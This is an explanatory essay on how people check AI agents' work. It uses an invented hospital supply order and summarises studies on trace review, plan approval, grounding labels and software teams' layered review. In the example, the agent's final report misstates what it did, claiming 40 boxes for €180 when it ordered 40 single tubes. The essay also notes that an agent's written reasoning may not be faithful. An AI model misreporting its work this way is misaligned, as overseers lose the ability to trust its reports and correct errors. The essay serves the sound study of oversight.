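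In an invented example, the hospital's supplies manager asks an agent to order 40 boxes of ST-4 sample tubes for at most €200, to arrive by Friday. A box holds 100 tubes and costs €4.50, and the supplier also sells single tubes for 10 cents. When the agent finishes, the manager can look at five things.

| Item | Content | Level | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Find the tubes, check the price, order 40 boxes for Friday | Conceptual | The model, before acting |
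| Written reasoning | This supplier normally delivers within two days. | Mostly conceptual | The model, between actions |
| Tool call | Item ST-4, quantity 40, unit "each" | Data-level | The model, with a copy in the log |
| Tool output | Order accepted: ST-4, 40 × each, €4.00 | Data-level | The supplier's system |
| Final report | I ordered 40 boxes for €180. They will arrive by Friday. | Conceptual | The model, after acting |

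The agent has bought 40 tubes instead of 4,000. Its report gives the wrong quantity and the wrong price, and the only support for the delivery date is the agent's own remark.

The levels are approximate, since written reasoning may contain exact figures and a tool output may be a web page or screenshot that anyone can read. The last column matters more to the manager, because all the conceptual items come from the model and only the tool output comes from outside it. If she reads only what is easiest to understand, she will see only the agent's own account.

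### Why the full trace and a one-line summary both fail

This order took one search and one purchase. *TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single task can involve thousands of tool calls. Reading a trace that long would take the supervisor more time than delegating the task was supposed to save.

Even a supervisor who reads everything might not find the fault. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) argues that an agent's failure may result from a series of decisions that each looked reasonable. Suppose an agent is ordering supplies for a ward and the usual supplier is out of stock, so it tries another. The second supplier has a minimum order for free delivery, so the agent adds some gloves, and the gloves take the total over a limit that applies to the whole ward.

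A summary such as "I ordered the tubes" gives too little detail. It would be true whether the agent ordered 40 boxes or 40 single tubes, and it omits the delivery date, which the agent never checked.

### Three studies of people checking an agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent uses a web browser, runs code and works with files. The system shows a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some familiarity with agents.

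In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and inspect anything the agent had done.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

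People found the trace long and repetitive. Many checked only the final result, or looked further only when something in it seemed unlikely. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The second study tested three shorter accounts of tasks the agent had already finished. Participants had to decide whether its answer was right, and they could still open the full trace. The researchers prepared these accounts by hand:

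- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made.

For the sample tubes, the specification might list "40 boxes" as a requirement and "standard delivery is fast enough" as an assumption.

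| Account | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 s |
| Citation summary | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The accounts came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. The participants' reasons are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One explained that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

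This is a serious problem for strategic explanations. A flowchart of the tube order would show the agent finding the right product, checking its price and placing an order, as it should have. An orderly account of the steps can therefore give the manager a reason to accept the result without checking it.

Leaving out the process also caused problems. Some participants had caught errors by noticing that a step was missing, and several found the specification disconnected from what the agent had done. Participants returned to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary. On average, they liked the full Magentic-UI display least of the four but ranked it best for checking an answer.

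For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace in a new interface. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary trace for four answers and the new interface for the other four, and had about five minutes per answer.

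| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in correct judgements is two out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and the two extra correct judgements came from right answers they would otherwise have rejected. With so few participants, the results for accuracy and speed are compatible with no effect. The rise in confidence when people missed an error is somewhat better supported, though the margin of error around it extends almost to zero.

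Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have reduced the difference between the two conditions, and people would probably put in less effort in everyday work.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They had deliberately based the ticks on the agent's trace, even where the trace was wrong. In the hospital, an agent that wrote "ordered 40 boxes" in its trace would get a green tick beside "40 boxes" even if that number was wrong.

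### Approving the plan does not check the action

Many agents show their plan and wait for approval, but reviewing a plan can't catch errors the agent makes later, when it carries the plan out. For example, a manager rightly approves the plan "Find the tubes, check the price, order 40 boxes for Friday". The agent then writes a tool call with the unit "each", which orders 40 single tubes instead of 40 boxes.

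If the agent's plan says "order 40 boxes" but its tool call orders single tubes, the supplier's system won't catch the error either, because customers do sometimes buy single tubes. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, note that the arguments of a tool call can be valid and still have the wrong meaning. The delivery agent's plan and actions had a similar mismatch when it counted unloading a shipment as delivering it.

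A second approval just before the purchase could help if it described the call in words the manager understands, such as "Order 40 single tubes for €4.00?" She would stop that order immediately, whereas "Place the order?" only repeats the plan. A conventional program should fill in the question from the call and the supplier's price, because the model might write "40 boxes" again.

Zhu and Cai warn that approval requests can be too frequent, too technical or too late to affect the decision that mattered, and that people may get used to accepting them. It makes sense to reserve them for actions that are expensive or hard to undo. Software can compare the unit in the call with the unit in the request every time.

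After the purchase, the best evidence is the order in the supplier's records. Zhu and Cai consider a verified final state across repeated trials stronger evidence than a persuasive transcript. One good result is weak evidence of reliability. If an agent fills a weekly order correctly 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 60 per cent chance ($0.95^{10}$) of filling ten orders in a row correctly.

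### The agent's account of itself

The model generates the final report in the same way as everything else it writes. Although the report looks like a record of the work, it can omit a failed search or describe what the agent planned to do instead of what it did. In the tube order, for example, €180 is the price of the 40 boxes in the plan.

A statement in the log can itself be one of these model outputs. In the failed pizza order, the log included the agent's statement that it had added three items to the basket. The participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. Nobody had compared the statement with the shop's page.

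Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several earlier works that warn that written reasoning may not be faithful to the process behind a model's output. Such reasoning is even more tempting to trust because it reads like the agent's thoughts. The agent's earlier text is usually part of the input when the model chooses its next action, so it can affect the choice. But the text may omit other influences, or give a respectable reason for a choice the model would have made anyway. A supervisor can't tell these cases apart by reading. Researchers can change the reasoning and see whether the action changes, or look for the relevant concepts inside the model.

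A manager reviewing an agent's work can separate its claims about events from its claims about reasons. If the agent says "I ordered 40 boxes", the supplier's confirmation can show that this is false. "I chose this supplier because it was the cheapest" is harder to check. The log can show that the agent had seen three prices and that this one was the lowest, but not that the agent chose the supplier for its price.

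Links to logged evidence therefore establish what happened and what information the agent had, but not why the model acted on that information. They are still worth requiring, because the first two cover most of what the manager has to answer for. Each link should lead to something from outside the model, such as the supplier's confirmation. A link from the final report to the agent's own remark about two-day delivery only connects one model output to another.

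### Comparing the agent's conclusions with its evidence

In September 2026, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), presented a method that makes this comparison throughout a trace. It works as follows:

1. A program puts the trace into a standard form that separates what the agent wrote from what its tools returned.
2. A language model divides the goal into requirements that a person could check one at a time.
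3. At each step, the language model proposes which requirements the agent treats as settled, judging by its next action. It also proposes evidence for each requirement and has to cite the place in the trace.
4. A conventional program discards proposals whose citations are missing or of the wrong kind. An optional check tests whether the cited passage really implies that the agent met the requirement.
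5. The program gives each requirement a label that describes how the agent's behaviour compares with the evidence.
6. A language model turns these results into an explanation of each step and a summary of the whole episode. Its instructions forbid it to add anything else.

Let $\beta_t(r)$ be 1 if the agent treats requirement $r$ as settled after step $t$, and 0 if not. Internal evidence, $\epsilon_t^{int}(r)$, comes from the agent's own notes and tool calls. External evidence, $\epsilon_t^{ext}(r)$, comes from what the tools returned. Each is 1 if the trace contains such evidence. The label is a function of the three values:

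$$\gamma_t(r) = f(\beta_t(r), \epsilon_t^{int}(r), \epsilon_t^{ext}(r))$$

This gives $2^3 = 8$ possible labels.

| Treated as settled? | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
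| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

In the first four rows, the agent's behaviour fits the evidence. The last four are discrepancies, such as when an agent misses external evidence and keeps searching for a price it has already found.

For the tube order, the method would look at the step where the agent places the order. The agent's next action is to report success, so it treats every requirement as settled.

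| Requirement | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-4 tubes | The call names ST-4 | The confirmation names ST-4 | Fully grounded |
| 40 boxes | None: the call asks for single tubes | None: the confirmation lists single tubes | Ungrounded |
| At most €200 | None | The confirmation gives €4.00 | Externally grounded |
| Arrival by Friday | The remark about two-day delivery | None | Self grounded |

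The explanation of this step might be "The agent placed the order and treated the quantity as settled, but neither its call nor the confirmation shows 40 boxes." The summary of the episode might be "The agent ordered the right type of tube within the budget. It reported 40 boxes, but the evidence shows 40 single tubes. The only evidence for the delivery date is the agent's note."

The example also shows two weaknesses in the method. First, it counts "self grounded" as agreement between behaviour and evidence, although the agent may have made up the two-day delivery. A supervisor should treat that label as a reason to check. Second, the method labels requirements, not every claim in the final report. The report's price of €180 is false, but the method records no discrepancy because the order did cost less than €200.

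Vineis and colleagues ran the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions with the help of tools. For 32 of these, a person built a reference version of the structured report directly from the trace. The method reproduced 82 per cent of the entries in the reference reports, counting an entry as wrong if any detail was wrong. The same language model reproduced 6 per cent when asked to fill in the whole report at once. The method scored lowest, at 64 per cent, on an existing collection of traces that did not show explicit calls to external tools.

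They also compared the method's summaries with those the same model wrote when simply given the trace and told to explain it. Human raters judged 46 per cent of these direct summaries unfaithful to the trace and were satisfied overall with 31 per cent, compared with 97 per cent of the method's summaries. Yet they thought 73 per cent of the direct summaries contained the essential information, so a summary can seem complete and still misreport what happened. For 99 of the 548 traces, the direct approach produced no summary even after 20 attempts. Some traces were too long for the model to process.

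When a second language model and people judged the same direct summaries, the model rated 83 per cent satisfactory and people rated 22 per cent satisfactory. A hospital that used one model to approve another's summaries would therefore accept many bad ones.

These results are encouraging, but the human ratings cover only 12 questions. The method's own language model also makes mistakes. For example, it might treat the "40" in the confirmation as evidence of 40 boxes. No one tested whether supervisors catch more errors with the explanations. They may not, since "fully grounded" could have the same effect on a busy manager as the green ticks did.

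### Shortening the trace automatically

Another approach keeps the order of events and shortens the text. Yang and colleagues' system arranges each round of an agent's work in three columns: the agent's written thought, its action and the resulting observation. A language model then condenses any entry longer than 100 words or 1,000 characters. Other parts of the system search for errors and their causes, first in each trace and then across many of them.

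Six experts scored its reports on failed runs in web research, customer service and programming. The reports averaged 71 out of 100, compared with 62 for reports from Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, using the same underlying models. The scores are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the shortening contributed. All 150 runs were known failures, so the system never had to determine whether a run had failed.

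Its intended readers are developers, who can return to the original trace when an entry looks odd. For a supervisor, shortening could remove the one detail that matters. The call for 40 single tubes is brief enough to remain intact, but a long page of delivery terms might be reduced to "the supplier's delivery terms". If that page stated that orders placed after Wednesday noon arrive on Monday, the manager would lose the evidence that the tubes will be late. Every shortened entry should therefore link to its original, and the system should keep any passage that is relevant to a requirement.

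### How software teams divide the work

Software engineers already face this problem every day, because coding agents write more code than anyone can read. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) draws on interviews with five practitioners and a survey of 50 computer science alumni. One interviewee estimated that reviewing an implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. Another described code that was "functionally correct, but nobody understands why".

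The interviewees responded by dividing supervision into three layers. Before the agent starts, they write specifications and conventions for it to follow. While it works and afterwards, automated tests and rule checkers reject code that breaks a stated rule. People then concentrate on questions software can't settle, such as whether the design makes sense and whether anyone will be able to maintain the code.

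In some teams, this means that engineers use plans and diagrams to review a program's architecture, or how its parts fit together, and examine the code only where necessary. They want someone to be able to reconstruct what happened when the system fails. The interviewee who argued for this most fully is one of the paper's two authors, although the other author chose and checked his quotations.

Reviewing the architecture, like approving a plan, can miss mistakes in the details. A diagram of the hospital's ordering software would show that it sends orders to the supplier, but not whether those orders use the right unit. The second layer has to catch a wrong unit, with a test that compares the unit in each order with the unit in the request. Some teams also use AI-generated diagrams, which may misrepresent the code just as an agent's final report may misrepresent its work. A conventional program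 that draws the diagram from the code would be safer.

The interviews record what practitioners do and think, but Stolze and Strässle did not measure whether layered supervision lets fewer defects through. One interviewee described a project in which AI-generated changes accumulated for several months without enough review, and the team had to discard and rebuild a substantial feature.

The right depth of review also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. One interviewee did not mind if nobody understood the individual lines of a short-lived prototype, but wanted to understand precisely every statement in a database migration, which moves or restructures stored data. By the same reasoning, the supplies manager could let automated checks handle routine orders for sample tubes and read the exact call herself when the agent orders a drug.
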